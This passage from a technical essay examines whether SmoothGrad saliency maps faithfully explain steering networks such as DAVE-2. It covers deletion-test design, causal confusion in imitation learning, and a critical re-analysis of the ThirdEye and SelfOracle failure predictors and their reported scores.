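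The object-level map had a built-in advantage because it scores an object by masking it and recording how the network's outputs change, which is almost the same procedure as the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. The comparison also included no random ranking, so it doesn't show whether the raw gradient was better than chance.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, adapted masking tests to networks that plan a path from six camera images. They used the distance between the original path and the new one as their measure, which would also work for a steering angle. To choose regions for a map, their method combines two criteria:

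- Necessity: the path should change a lot when the selected regions are masked.
- Sufficiency: the path should stay nearly the same when everything else is masked.

They argue that either criterion alone can mislead. High necessity may only mean that the mask disrupted the network, and high sufficiency may only mean that the selected background was redundant.

They tested three ways of making maps on 1,000 samples from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. All three use masking rather than gradients. On the BridgeAD planner, RISE, which averages the effects of many random masks, had a deletion score of 0.424 (lower is better). Their own method scored 0.210, and EAGLE, a slower search, scored 0.151. The last two choose regions by how masking affects the output, so they share the advantage of Zhang and colleagues' object-level map.

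*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) warns that a method that directly optimises its test score can get excellent results by triggering computations in the network that the unaltered image does not support. SmoothGrad never masks anything, so a masking test would be more independent of how the map was made. SmoothGrad is also much faster than EAGLE, which took about 21 minutes per sample on BridgeAD. Yang and colleagues suggest gradient-based methods as a possible route to real-time maps.

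### Classifier methods on driving models

Shi, Li and colleagues warn in *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions* that methods designed for image classifiers often give misleading results when applied directly to driving models. They studied a lane-change model and a network that chooses whether to go forward, brake, turn left or turn right. They criticize the family of methods that includes integrated gradients.

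One problem is the choice of reference image. For a classifier with thousands of categories, researchers usually look for a reference that brings the category's score close to zero. With only three or four possible actions, the decision can change as soon as the score falls below average, so a reference that scores zero is more extreme than necessary. The straight path from the reference to the real image can also pass through mixtures of the two that have large gradients in irrelevant places.

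The researchers covered some of the highlighted regions in example images with grey. The score for the chosen action barely fell, and sometimes rose, so these highlights were misleading, at least for that kind of change. The researchers used the examples to promote a new method, which did best on most but not all of their measures.

The warning applies only partly to SmoothGrad. It uses no reference image or path, but it does average gradients over artificial images, and a road scene with strong noise may be as unfamiliar to the network as a mixture of a road and a blank image. A steering angle is also less like a classifier's output than a choice between four actions is, so success on those networks would not guarantee success on DAVE-2.

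### Good driving with unreadable maps

Chalom (2024), in *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*, reproduced NVIDIA's steering task with six convolutional networks. His method, GradSUM, compares Grad-CAM maps with segmentation maps, which label each part of the image by what it shows. By this measure, only three of the six networks had learned meaningful information about the scene.

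Two deliberately simple networks did well on the training data but poorly on other data, and their overall activation in the GradSUM analysis was close to zero. Their poor results on other data support the conclusion that they had learned little of use. Conclusions about the other networks depend on the assumptions that Grad-CAM is faithful and that a good network highlights the parts of the scene people consider relevant. A network that steered well using an unexpected cue could fail this test even if its map were correct.

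Such mismatches do seem to occur. In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) worked with CIL++, a network that controls steering and acceleration from three camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command. They write that even when the network drives perfectly, its activation maps are "far from human-readable". They base this on experience and did not measure it. As with the ResNet50 map from Du and colleagues, the network may be using an unfamiliar strategy, or the maps may be misleading.

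Their remedy was to train the network to produce readable maps. They made masks of vehicles, pedestrians, traffic signs, lane markings and road borders, and penalised the network when its attention differed from them:

L = λ_act · L_act + λ_att · L_att

L_act is the error in the driving commands, L_att is the mismatch between the attention and the mask, and the two λ values set their relative importance. The networks trained this way drove better in simulation, especially when training data was scarce. But training with L_att pushes attention toward cars and lane markings, so it is expected to be there afterwards. Someone would still have to remove a highlighted car from the image to find out whether the steering depends on it.

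### A deletion test for SmoothGrad

A deletion test for a steering network could work like this:

1. Choose frames that were not in the training data, with equal numbers of straights and bends.
2. Compute a signed SmoothGrad map of each frame, using a noise level that leaves the steering nearly unchanged. Merge the colour planes and rank the pixels by absolute value.
3. Mask the top 10%, which is 1,320 of DAVE-2's 13,200 pixels, and record how many degrees the steering angle changes in either direction.
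4. Repeat step 3 with 1,320 pixels chosen by each of the comparison methods.

Removing random pixels shows how much the steering changes when any tenth of the image is missing. Comparing the map with an edge detector shows whether it does more than trace outlines, and comparing it with the raw gradient shows whether averaging over noisy copies helps. The last comparison is with a fixed mask, a rectangle 60 pixels wide and 22 high at the bottom centre of every frame, which also covers 1,320 pixels.

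The numbers below are invented. They give the average change in steering angle over 200 straight frames and 200 bends.

| Pixels masked | Straights | Bends |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.4° | 0.9° |
| Edge detector | 1.1° | 2.4° |
| Raw gradient | 1.0° | 2.2° |
| SmoothGrad | 1.6° | 3.9° |
| Fixed road mask | 1.7° | 2.9° |

SmoothGrad's effect is about four times as large as that of random pixels on both kinds of road, but on straights the fixed mask does slightly better without using the network or the frame. The camera is attached to the car and the driver keeps to the lane, so the lane markings are in nearly the same place in every straight frame. A map can therefore beat random pixels on straights just by highlighting where the road usually is.

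On bends, the markings move away from their usual position, and SmoothGrad's lead of 1 degree over the fixed mask suggests that its maps follow the markings. This lead would barely show in the average over a test set with few bends. If 90% of the frames were straight, the averages would be 1.83 degrees for SmoothGrad and 1.82 for the fixed mask.

Straight frames have another drawback. A network that can no longer detect the road may steer straight ahead, because that is the most common command in its training data. On a straight road, the steering angle would then hardly change, even if the mask had removed everything the network relied on.

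The fixed rectangle is solid, whereas SmoothGrad's top pixels may be scattered, so the difference in shape could also affect the result. The researchers could control for this by masking each frame with the SmoothGrad map of a different frame. The borrowed map has the same general shape and tends to highlight the same parts of the image, but it contains no information about the current scene. If masking with it changed the steering as much as masking with the correct map, the maps would be no use for explaining individual decisions.

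The number of separate bends matters more than the number of frames. Suppose the difference between SmoothGrad and the fixed mask has a standard deviation of 3 degrees across frames. With 200 independent frames, the standard error of the average difference is 3/√200 ≈ 0.21 degrees, so an average difference of 1 degree is unlikely to be chance. If the frames come from only 20 bends and frames from the same bend are nearly identical, the standard error is about 3/√20 ≈ 0.67 degrees, and the same difference could easily be chance.

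Researchers also need to say whether they mean the angle of the steering wheel or of the front wheels. DAVE-2 outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius. Kim and Canny convert this to a steering-wheel angle using the distance between the axles, the steering ratio and a correction for speed. For a car with 2.7 metres between its axles and a steering ratio of 15, a change in 1/r of 0.001 per metre at low speed is about 2.3 degrees at the steering wheel but only 0.15 degrees at the front wheels.

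### What to put in place of the masked pixels

A pixel can't be left empty, so masking it means replacing its value with another. In the earlier network that steers by two lane markings, y = 0.5L − 0.5R, both markings have brightness 0.8 and the car goes straight. The table shows the effect of replacing the left marking with different values.

| Replacement for the left marking | Brightness | Change in steering |
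|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −0.40 |
| Asphalt | 0.3 | −0.25 |
| Medium grey | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| White | 1 | +0.10 |

The effect varies fourfold in size and reverses direction with the white replacement. Every row gives the network's actual response, but only the asphalt row shows what would happen if the marking had worn away.

Replacement pixels can also form a new object. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, report that an earlier group avoided plain grey backgrounds when restoring an image's important pixels because an oval patch of real pixels on grey might make a classifier detect a balloon. Similarly, a steering network could mistake the long straight edges of a black rectangle on a road for a kerb. The steering angle would then change because of those edges, and the map would score as if it had found an important region.

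Blurring avoids adding hard edges but may remove too little information. A network that can still detect a blurred lane marking will keep steering by it, so the marking will seem unimportant.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) accounts for this problem in its definition of faithfulness, which requires scores to predict the effects of input changes of a kind the model encountered in training. By that standard, a test with grey patches is valid only for a steering network trained on images with grey patches. Retraining DAVE-2 on such images would produce a different network, as remove-and-retrain tests do.

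For an existing network, it is safer to cover the lane markings with asphalt copied from elsewhere in the frame, and part of the verge with copied grass. The researchers can repeat the test with another realistic replacement and check whether the map methods rank in the same order. They can also paste the same patch onto an empty stretch of road. If the steering changes there too, the patch itself is affecting the network.

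### Keeping left and right apart

The test above ignores whether the steering moved left or right. Hama and colleagues developed a version for predicted quantities that keeps the sign of the change. The researcher replaces the inputs one at a time and plots the output after each step. For a steering angle, with right as positive, one run starts with the pixels whose replacement should move the steering furthest right, and the other starts with those that should move it furthest left.

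A classifier's confidence usually falls towards zero as pixels disappear, so the area under the curve is a natural score. A steering angle can start and end at any value. Hama and colleagues therefore draw a straight line from the first output to the last and measure the area between this line and the curve:

A = Σⱼ f(x⁽ʲ⁾) − ((n + 1)/2) · (f(x) + f(x′))

Here x⁽ʲ⁾ is the image after j replacements, for j from 0 to n, and x′ is the image after all n. In the left-first run, the area below the line counts as positive.

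In the two-marking network, with black as the replacement, removing the right marking moves the steering to +0.4, and removing the left one as well brings it back to 0. The right-first run is 0, +0.4, 0, which gives an area of 0.4. The left-first run also gives 0.4. A test that compared only the first and last outputs would find no change, although the network depends entirely on the two markings.

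A faithful gradient map can fail this test if the researcher ranks pixels by gradient alone. The left marking has the larger gradient, +0.5, so it would come first in the right-first run. But replacing it with black lowers its pixel values, so the steering moves left and the score is −0.4, the worst possible. To predict the effect of a replacement, the researcher has to multiply each gradient by the change in that pixel's value.

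This may partly explain a poor result for the raw gradient. Hama and colleagues trained a network to predict house prices in Bangalore and ran the test on 391 houses. The table gives the average areas, where higher is better. Kernel SHAP estimates each input's effect by trying many combinations of inputs.

| Method | Largest increases first | Largest decreases first |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 0.423 |
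| Integrated gradients | 0.572 | 0.422 |
| Gradient times input | 0.206 | 0.185 |
| Random order | −0.020 | −0.023 |
| Raw gradient | −0.093 | −0.098 |

The raw gradient did worse than a random order. Hama and colleagues point out that it ignores the replacement values, which the better methods use. Most of the inputs were also yes-or-no facts about a house, so the effect of a tiny change in them means little. The study did not include SmoothGrad or images, so it is more a reason to design the test carefully than evidence against SmoothGrad on road scenes.

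A random order does not always score zero on average in a single run. Suppose a network steers 6 degrees left if it detects at least one of two markings, and straight ahead otherwise. Whichever marking is removed first, the outputs are −6, −6 and 0. The area is −12 + 9 = −3 in the right-first run and +3 in the left-first run. Hama and colleagues proved that the sum of the two areas averages zero for random orders, however the inputs interact. Adding the two scores therefore gives a fairer comparison than either run alone.

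### Causal confusion

A steering network can depend on exactly the pixels its map highlights and still have learned a wrong rule for driving. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to brake from images showing both the road and the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can match the recordings by braking when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking and not its cause. When the network drives, the light stays off until the network brakes, so the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian.

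Ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal this, because the light and the braking also occur together in the recordings set aside for testing. de Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, run in a realistic driving game, that compared networks with and without information about the car's recent path.

| Measure | With past path | Without past path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
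| Distance driven | 144.9 | 269.0 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The extra information improved the predictions but made the driving worse. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the same pattern of low error on recorded data and poor performance once the network is in control.

In the dashboard example, a faithful map would highlight the brake light. An engineer would recognise the network's mistake at once, but only from already knowing that the light doesn't cause braking. The map shows what the network's output depends on, not why the human driver braked, so it doesn't distinguish a highlighted brake light from a highlighted pedestrian. A deletion test wouldn't expose the mistake either, because covering the light would stop the network from braking and the map would pass the test.

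The problem is harder to detect when the right and wrong strategies use the same pixels. On a bend, the car's angle to the lane markings partly reflects how the driver has just been steering. One network could use the markings to return to the centre of the lane, while another could use them to estimate the current turn and continue it. The saliency maps for both networks would highlight the markings. NVIDIA's shifted and rotated training images discourage the second strategy because the correct steering command for them differs from the driver's. An engineer could tell the two networks apart by shifting the image and checking whether each network steers back towards the centre.

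Researchers can still use a map to decide which experiment to run. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Decision-Making of Autonomous Driving via Semantic Attribution*, argue that ordinary heatmaps show where the important features are but not what they represent. Their method links highlighted regions to types of object. In one scene, it suggested that a network had treated a green reflection on a building as a traffic light. To test this, the researchers added red circles to the front view in the validation images, and 27.6% of the network's decisions became wrong. Adding circles of other colours would have shown how much the red mattered.

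Causal confusion remains unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls it a persistent risk in imitation learning and notes that each known form has needed its own fix, except when an expert is repeatedly asked for the right action, which is expensive. One form is the copycat problem, in which a network that receives past observations learns to repeat its previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this problem widespread. Another form is the inertia problem, in which a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped.

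DAVE-2 does not receive past frames or the speed, but many later driving networks do. A SmoothGrad map of the camera image would not show the inertia problem at all, because the speed reading is not part of the image. The engineer would also have to compute the gradient with respect to the speed, or change the speed reading while keeping the image fixed and see whether the car starts to move.

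## Using the maps to predict driving failures

A failure predictor is a program that monitors a driving network and warns before the car leaves the road. If saliency maps change in a recognisable way before failures, the predictor can use that change to raise an alarm, even if nobody can tell from the maps what the network relies on.

### Predicting the steering error from a map

Mohseni and colleagues built an early predictor of this kind by training a second network on VisualBackProp masks. They trained it to predict PilotNet's error on each frame, defined as PilotNet's steering angle minus the human driver's. They made the masks with a weakly trained PilotNet because a highly accurate one would have made too few errors for the second network to learn from.

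The researchers set the threshold for unsafe steering at an error of 5 degrees and measured how many unsafe cases the predictor caught. For comparison, they trained the same kind of predictor on camera images.

| Steering-wheel angle | Caught using maps | Caught using camera images |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30° | 42% | 18% |
| 30–60° | 56% | 51% |
| 60–90° | 68% | 68% |

The maps helped mainly at small steering angles. However, Mohseni and colleagues gave no false-alarm rates, so the predictor may have caught more errors only because it issued more warnings. PilotNet did worst at intersections and sharp turns, possibly because it had no navigation data showing which way the driver meant to go. A predictor could learn to expect large errors at intersections without any information about which parts of the image PilotNet uses.

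For a fixed network, the mask is computed from the image, so it can't contain any information about the road that the image lacks. If the maps really were better inputs, they probably made the information easier to learn from a fairly small dataset of 54,000 frames.

### How ThirdEye works

ThirdEye learns only from normal driving and needs no examples of failures. Stocco and colleagues based it on the idea that unusual maps accompany unexpected conditions. It works as follows:

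1. Compute a SmoothGrad map for each frame of normal driving, using 20% noise and 20 noisy copies.
2. Reduce each map to a single number, its score.
3. Divide the sequence of scores into windows of equal length that do not overlap, and take either the maximum or the mean of each window.
4. Fit a Gamma distribution to the window scores and set the alarm threshold at its 95th percentile.
5. Compute window scores in the same way while the car is driving, and warn when one exceeds the threshold.

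Stocco and colleagues tested three scores. The map average is the mean of all the values in the map. The frame-change score compares the map with the previous frame's map. The reconstruction error is the difference between the map and a copy made by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input, here to two numbers, and then rebuild it. The autoencoder was trained only on maps from normal driving, so the error should be larger for unusual ones.

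The Gamma distribution describes quantities that are always positive and often have a long upper tail. Its density is

p(z) = z^(κ−1) exp(−z/θ) / (Γ(κ)θ^κ), z > 0

where κ sets the shape, θ sets the scale and Γ is the gamma function. If κ = 4 and θ = 0.05, for example, the average score is 0.20 and the 95th percentile is 0.39. Allowing only 1% false alarms would raise the threshold to 0.50, and allowing 0.1% would raise it to 0.65.

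A 5% false-alarm rate is high for a car. With one-second windows, it means about 180 false alarms in an hour of normal driving, and even a 1% rate means 36.

### What the scores measure

As Stocco and colleagues print it, the frame-change score is

Dₜ = (1/M) Σᵢ (hₜ,ᵢ − hₜ₋₁,ᵢ) = Hₜ − Hₜ₋₁

where hₜ,ᵢ is value i of the map for frame t, M is the number of values and Hₜ is the map's average. The score is therefore just the change in the average. If a highlight moves from the road to the sky without fading, the increases and decreases cancel.

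The table compares this formula with the average of the absolute differences. The highlight has a strength of 1 and covers 5% of an otherwise blank map.

| Change between frames | Printed formula | Average absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| The highlight moves to a new place | 0 | 0.10 |
| The highlight fades to half its strength | −0.025 | 0.025 |
| The highlight doubles in strength | +0.05 | 0.05 |

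The printed formula misses the kind of change that Stocco and colleagues use to motivate ThirdEye. In their example, the highlights lie on both lane edges during normal driving, and some move to the background a few seconds before the car leaves the road.

The formula is probably not a simple misprint, since the conference slides of Stocco and colleagues contain it too. So does Prazeres (2023), in *ADS Testing with Attention*, a master's thesis by one of ThirdEye's developers. The program may still compute absolute differences. Stocco and colleagues chose the Gamma distribution because all their scores were positive, but a signed difference is negative about half the time. Taking the maximum of each window would hide most of the negative values, but taking the mean would not. Over a window of N frames, the mean of the printed score is only

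(H_N − H₀)/N

where H₀ is the average for the last frame before the window. With mean windows, the frame-change score still caught 99% of the failures of deliberately faulted networks one second ahead, 80% two seconds ahead and 67% three seconds ahead. Under the printed formula, the map's average would have had to rise unusually fast in nearly all of the final windows. Absolute differences are a simpler explanation. *ASE 2022*, embengnoob's copy of the project's code repository, names the script that evaluates this score, so anyone reusing ThirdEye should check the calculation there.

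Absolute differences would also include the flicker caused by SmoothGrad's random noise. This flicker grows when the network's gradients vary more between noisy copies of the image, so the score could rise even if no highlight had moved.

The explanation for using the map average seems to conflict with the alarm rule. Stocco and colleagues expect strong highlights on the lane in normal driving and weaker, more scattered ones in bad driving, which suggests that the average should fall before a failure. But ThirdEye sounds the alarm when the average is high. Prazeres repeats both the explanation and the rule. The rule worked fairly well in the test, so the average seems to have risen before many failures.

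Rescaling could explain this. ThirdEye uses the SmoothGrad program in tf-keras-vis, whose default rescaling changes the average to

H′ = (H − h_min)/(h_max − h_min)

where h_min and h_max are the smallest and largest values in the map. This measures how widely the highlights are spread, because rescaling removes their overall strength. The numbers below are invented.

| | Highlights on the lane | Scattered highlights |
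|---|---|---|
| Highlighted share of the map | 5% | 20% |
| Value of the highlighted pixels | 4 | 0.5 |
| Value of all other pixels | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Average before rescaling | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Average after rescaling | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The scattered map has the lower average before rescaling but the higher average afterwards. If ThirdEye kept the library's default rescaling, an alarm for high averages would make sense, but the stated reason about lower intensity would not. Stocco and colleagues do not say which setting they used.

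Rescaling also makes the score depend heavily on one pixel. If the largest value in a map doubles and nothing else changes, the rescaled average falls by about half. Part of that largest value may be sampling error, since each map uses only 20 noisy copies.

If we kept the gradients' signs, their average would instead measure the network's sensitivity to overall brightness, because the sum of the signed gradients is the network's response to brightening every pixel equally. This average would be zero for the earlier network that steers by two lane markings, with gradients of +0.5 and −0.5.

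### The 2022 test

Stocco and colleagues tested ThirdEye in a driving simulator from Udacity, with DAVE-2 steering at a constant 30 miles per hour. They had trained the network in sunny weather and caused failures in three ways:

- Extreme weather: 21 laps with changes of daylight, rain, snow or fog, often in combination.
- Moderate weather: 30 laps with only rain, snow or fog, at intensities from 10% to 100%, and without the darker sky.
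- Faulty networks: 20 laps in sunshine, each with a version of DAVE-2 that a program had deliberately spoiled.

embengnoob's copy of the repository lists 18 of the faulty networks. The faults include wrong steering labels in the training data, unsuitable activation functions and excessive dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. Stocco and colleagues left out networks that failed constantly, because they wanted cars that could drive for a while before leaving the road.

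The laps produced 349 failures, about two thirds of them from the faulty networks. The researchers compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, an earlier predictor that applies an autoencoder to the camera images instead of the maps. For each failure, they checked whether each predictor gave a warning in a one-second window one, two or three seconds earlier.

Recall is the share of failures that the predictor catches, and precision is the share of warnings that are correct. F3 combines the two but gives more weight to recall. The table gives averages over the three groups of laps and the three warning times, using the maximum score in each window.

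| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, map average | 55% | 89% | 83% |
| ThirdEye, frame change | 44% | 99% | 85% |
| ThirdEye, reconstruction error | 44% | 96% | 85% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 86% | 57% |

Using the mean of each window instead lowered the F3 of the frame-change score to 61%.

SelfOracle's 57% average appears too low. In extreme weather, its reported precision of 23% and recall of 87% give an F3 of about 68%, but the published value is 33%. The same three F3 values also appear for mean windows, even though the precision and recall differ, so a copying error seems likely. Averaging scores from separate weather conditions could also lower F3, but it would not explain the identical values. With 68% in place of 33%, SelfOracle's overall average would be about 69%, and ThirdEye's lead would shrink from 28 percentage points to 16.

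Reconstruction error allows the closest comparison between maps and images, because both predictors use an autoencoder that compresses its input to two numbers. In extreme weather, F3 recalculated from the published precision and recall was 72% for the maps and 68% for the images. The maps' advantage was larger in moderate weather (82% against 69%) and largest for the faulty networks (96% against 69%).

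The result for the faulty networks is hard to interpret. Stocco and colleagues set the alarm threshold using laps driven by the original DAVE-2. A network with different activation functions may produce unusual maps all the time, even when it is driving well. In describing their measures, they say they counted false alarms on normal laps, which the original network also drove, but elsewhere they say they measured precision in abnormal conditions. If they counted false alarms only on normal laps, an alarm that sounded throughout every faulty network's lap would have perfect recall and no extra false alarms.

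The results over time are consistent with such a constant alarm. The frame-change score's recall was 100% one second before a failure and still 98% three seconds before, and Stocco and colleagues attribute the stable results for faulty networks to uncertainty that is always present in them. But in one of their examples, the score rose sharply a few seconds before a faulty network missed a right-hand bend, so at least some warnings were tied to a particular failure.

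The 349 failures also provide less independent evidence than 349 separate tests would, because they came from 71 laps in one simulator. Failures on the same lap share the same weather or the same faulty network.

### What F3 rewards

With precision P and recall R, the score is

F3 = 10PR/(9P + R)

In terms of correct warnings (TP), missed failures (FN) and false alarms (FP), this becomes

F3 = 10·TP/(10·TP + 9·FN + FP)

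A missed failure therefore counts nine times as much as a false alarm. Stocco and colleagues chose this weighting because missing a failure is dangerous, while a false alarm is mainly annoying.

| Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

A predictor that catches every failure scores 77% even if three out of four warnings are false, while one that never gives a false alarm but misses half the failures scores only 53%. ThirdEye's score of 85% is therefore compatible with its precision of 44%, which means more than half of its warnings were false.

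Precision also depends on how much normal driving the test includes. Suppose a predictor catches every failure and raises a false alarm in 5% of normal windows. With 100 failures and 1,000 normal windows, it gives 50 false alarms and has a precision of 67%. With 10,000 normal windows, the precision falls to 17%. If a car failed once in ten hours, there would be 36,000 one-second windows and about 1,800 false alarms for each correct warning. The F3 score would then be below 0.01, although the predictor's ability to tell failures from normal driving would not have changed.

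### The 2024 comparison

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares ThirdEye, using its frame-change score, with SelfOracle and two methods that estimate a network's uncertainty from the spread of several predictions. Two of the three researchers had helped develop ThirdEye. They reused the same three groups of laps but counted 265 failures instead of 349.

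One of these, a deep ensemble, consists of several copies of DAVE-2 trained from different random starting weights. The uncertainty is the variance of their steering angles:

U(x) = (1/N) Σₙ (fₙ(x) − f̄(x))²

where fₙ(x) is the angle from network n, f̄(x) is the average angle and N is the number of networks. If five networks give angles of 3.0, 3.2, 2.9, 3.1 and 3.3 degrees, the variance is 0.02. If an unfamiliar scene produces −2, 4, 1, 7 and 0 degrees, it is 10.

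The other method, Monte Carlo dropout, uses one network and randomly switches off some of its units on each pass. The best version switched off 5% of them and made 32 predictions per image.

| Predictor | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 78% | 94% | 90% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 predictions | 37% | 92% | 76% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75% |
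| ThirdEye, frame change | 24% | 88% | 66% |

ThirdEye thus went from clearly outperforming SelfOracle to trailing it by 9 percentage points. The table shows the F3 scores for each group of laps in both studies, with the recalculated 2022 values for SelfOracle in brackets.

| Laps | ThirdEye, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2024 | SelfOracle, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 80% | 66% | 33% (68%) | 92% |
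| Moderate weather | 80% | 47% | 69% | 76% |
| Faulty networks | 96% | 84% | 69% | 57% |
| Average | 85% | 66% | 57% (69%) | 75% |

Grewal and colleagues attribute the changes to the length of the windows. The earlier studies used 15 frames per window, but the laps came from different computers that recorded at different frame rates. Fifteen frames cover one second at 15 frames per second but only half a second at 30, so a window labelled "three seconds before the failure" could be just one and a half seconds before it. Grewal and colleagues calculated the real frame rate and matched the windows to it. They say in one place that they changed all three groups and in another that they changed the extreme-weather laps, so it is unclear exactly which laps the correction covered.

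The alarm thresholds changed as well. Grewal and colleagues tried five thresholds and reported each method at its best one. ThirdEye's false-alarm rate stayed at 5%, but SelfOracle's fell from 5% to 1%. In extreme weather, SelfOracle's precision rose from 23% to 72%. Cutting false alarms to a fifth without losing any correct warnings would by itself have raised precision to about 60%, so the stricter threshold could account for much of the gain.

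The threshold stayed the same, so it can't explain ThirdEye's decline. The new windows are a plausible cause, but the smaller number of failures may also have contributed, and Grewal and colleagues do not explain that difference. If the 2022 value for SelfOracle is an error, ThirdEye's fall of 19 points contributed far more to the reversal than SelfOracle's rise of about 6.

The new ranking also depends on giving the three groups equal weight. SelfOracle was well ahead in both kinds of weather, but ThirdEye was 27 points ahead on the faulty networks. In 2022 the faulty networks caused 66% of the failures. If they had that weight in the 2024 average, ThirdEye would score at least 71% and SelfOracle at most 69%, no matter how the remaining weight was divided between the two weather groups. The 2024 ranking therefore doesn't show that images are always better than maps for predicting failures.

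The ensembles' lead is more secure, because even the five-network version beat ThirdEye in every group. The exact size of the lead is less certain. Grewal and colleagues chose the thresholds based on results from the same failures they used for the final scores, which tends to make every method look better than it would on new laps. The ensembles' threshold should give false alarms in only 0.1% of normal windows. A lap of a few hundred windows provides almost no direct evidence about such rare scores, so the threshold depends on the Gamma distribution being accurate in its extreme tail.

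### Running cost

Stocco and colleagues preferred maps to other methods that use the network's internals, partly because they considered those methods too computationally demanding for real-time use. Grewal and colleagues measured the computational demand on a 16-thread processor, without using the graphics card.

| Predictor | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 2.5 ms | not reported |
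| Ensemble of 50 networks | 17.7 ms | 1.37 GB |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 predictions | 13.6 ms | 0.64 GB |
| SelfOracle | 12.8 ms | 27.6 GB |
| ThirdEye | 105 times as long as the ensembles | 7.3 GB |

If the factor of 105 refers to the five-network ensemble, ThirdEye needed about 0.26 seconds per image, so it could process only about four images a second. At 30 miles per hour, the car would travel about 3.5 metres before the next map was ready.

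SmoothGrad is inherently slower than a small ensemble, because it needs 20 gradient calculations per image, while five networks need only five predictions. A gradient calculation typically takes two or three times as long as a prediction, which would make SmoothGrad about 8 to 12 times slower. The rest of the measured gap probably comes from the software, because tf-keras-vis processes the noisy copies one after another. Running them together on a graphics card would likely be much faster, so the measured time is a fair guide to this implementation but not a lower limit for SmoothGrad.

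### Prediction without explanation

Even perfect failure prediction would not show that the maps were faithful. ThirdEye's map average does not depend on where the highlights are. If a program shuffled the pixels of every map in the same way, moving the highlights from the lane to random places, each map's average would stay the same. The frame-change score would also stay the same, with or without absolute values. The alarms would therefore come at the same moments, even though the maps would highlight the wrong places.

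A map can also signal unusual input without depending on the network. Falling snow adds many small edges to an image, so an edge detector would produce a map with a higher average in snow. This DAVE-2 was never trained in snow, so an alarm based on that average could predict its failures even though the edge map would contain no information about how the network steers.

The faulty networks are better evidence that ThirdEye's maps reflect the network, since they drove in the same sunny weather as the original. But the comparison shows only that the maps change when the weights change, which is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

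Predicting these failures also doesn't require looking inside the faulty network. Grewal and colleagues kept only networks that could drive several laps without leaving the track, so their ensembles contained no faulty ones. The ensembles apparently scored images that the earlier study had recorded while the faulty networks were driving. The 50-network ensemble reached an F3 of 93% on those laps, probably because its networks disagreed when the car was in an unusual position on the road.

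Conversely, a faithful map may give no warning of a failure. Suppose a steering network follows the brightest line on the road, and a repair crew has left a bright strip of tape that leads onto the verge. A faithful map highlights the tape as strongly as it would a lane marking. The map's average stays normal and its highlights move smoothly from frame to frame, so neither measure triggers an alarm before the car drives off the road.

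An experiment could test whether ThirdEye needs faithful maps to predict failures by keeping its procedure and replacing only the maps. One version would use an edge detector. Another would use SmoothGrad maps from a separately trained steering network that receives the same images but does not control the car. Each version would need its own threshold from normal driving, and all of them, including the original, should be tested on the same failures at the same false-alarm rate. If the edge maps predicted failures as well as the original maps, ThirdEye would not need the network's gradients. If the other network's maps did, ThirdEye would not need information specific to the network driving the car. If the original maps were clearly better than both, they would contain useful information about that network, but a deletion test would still be needed to check whether its steering depends on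 the highlighted pixels.
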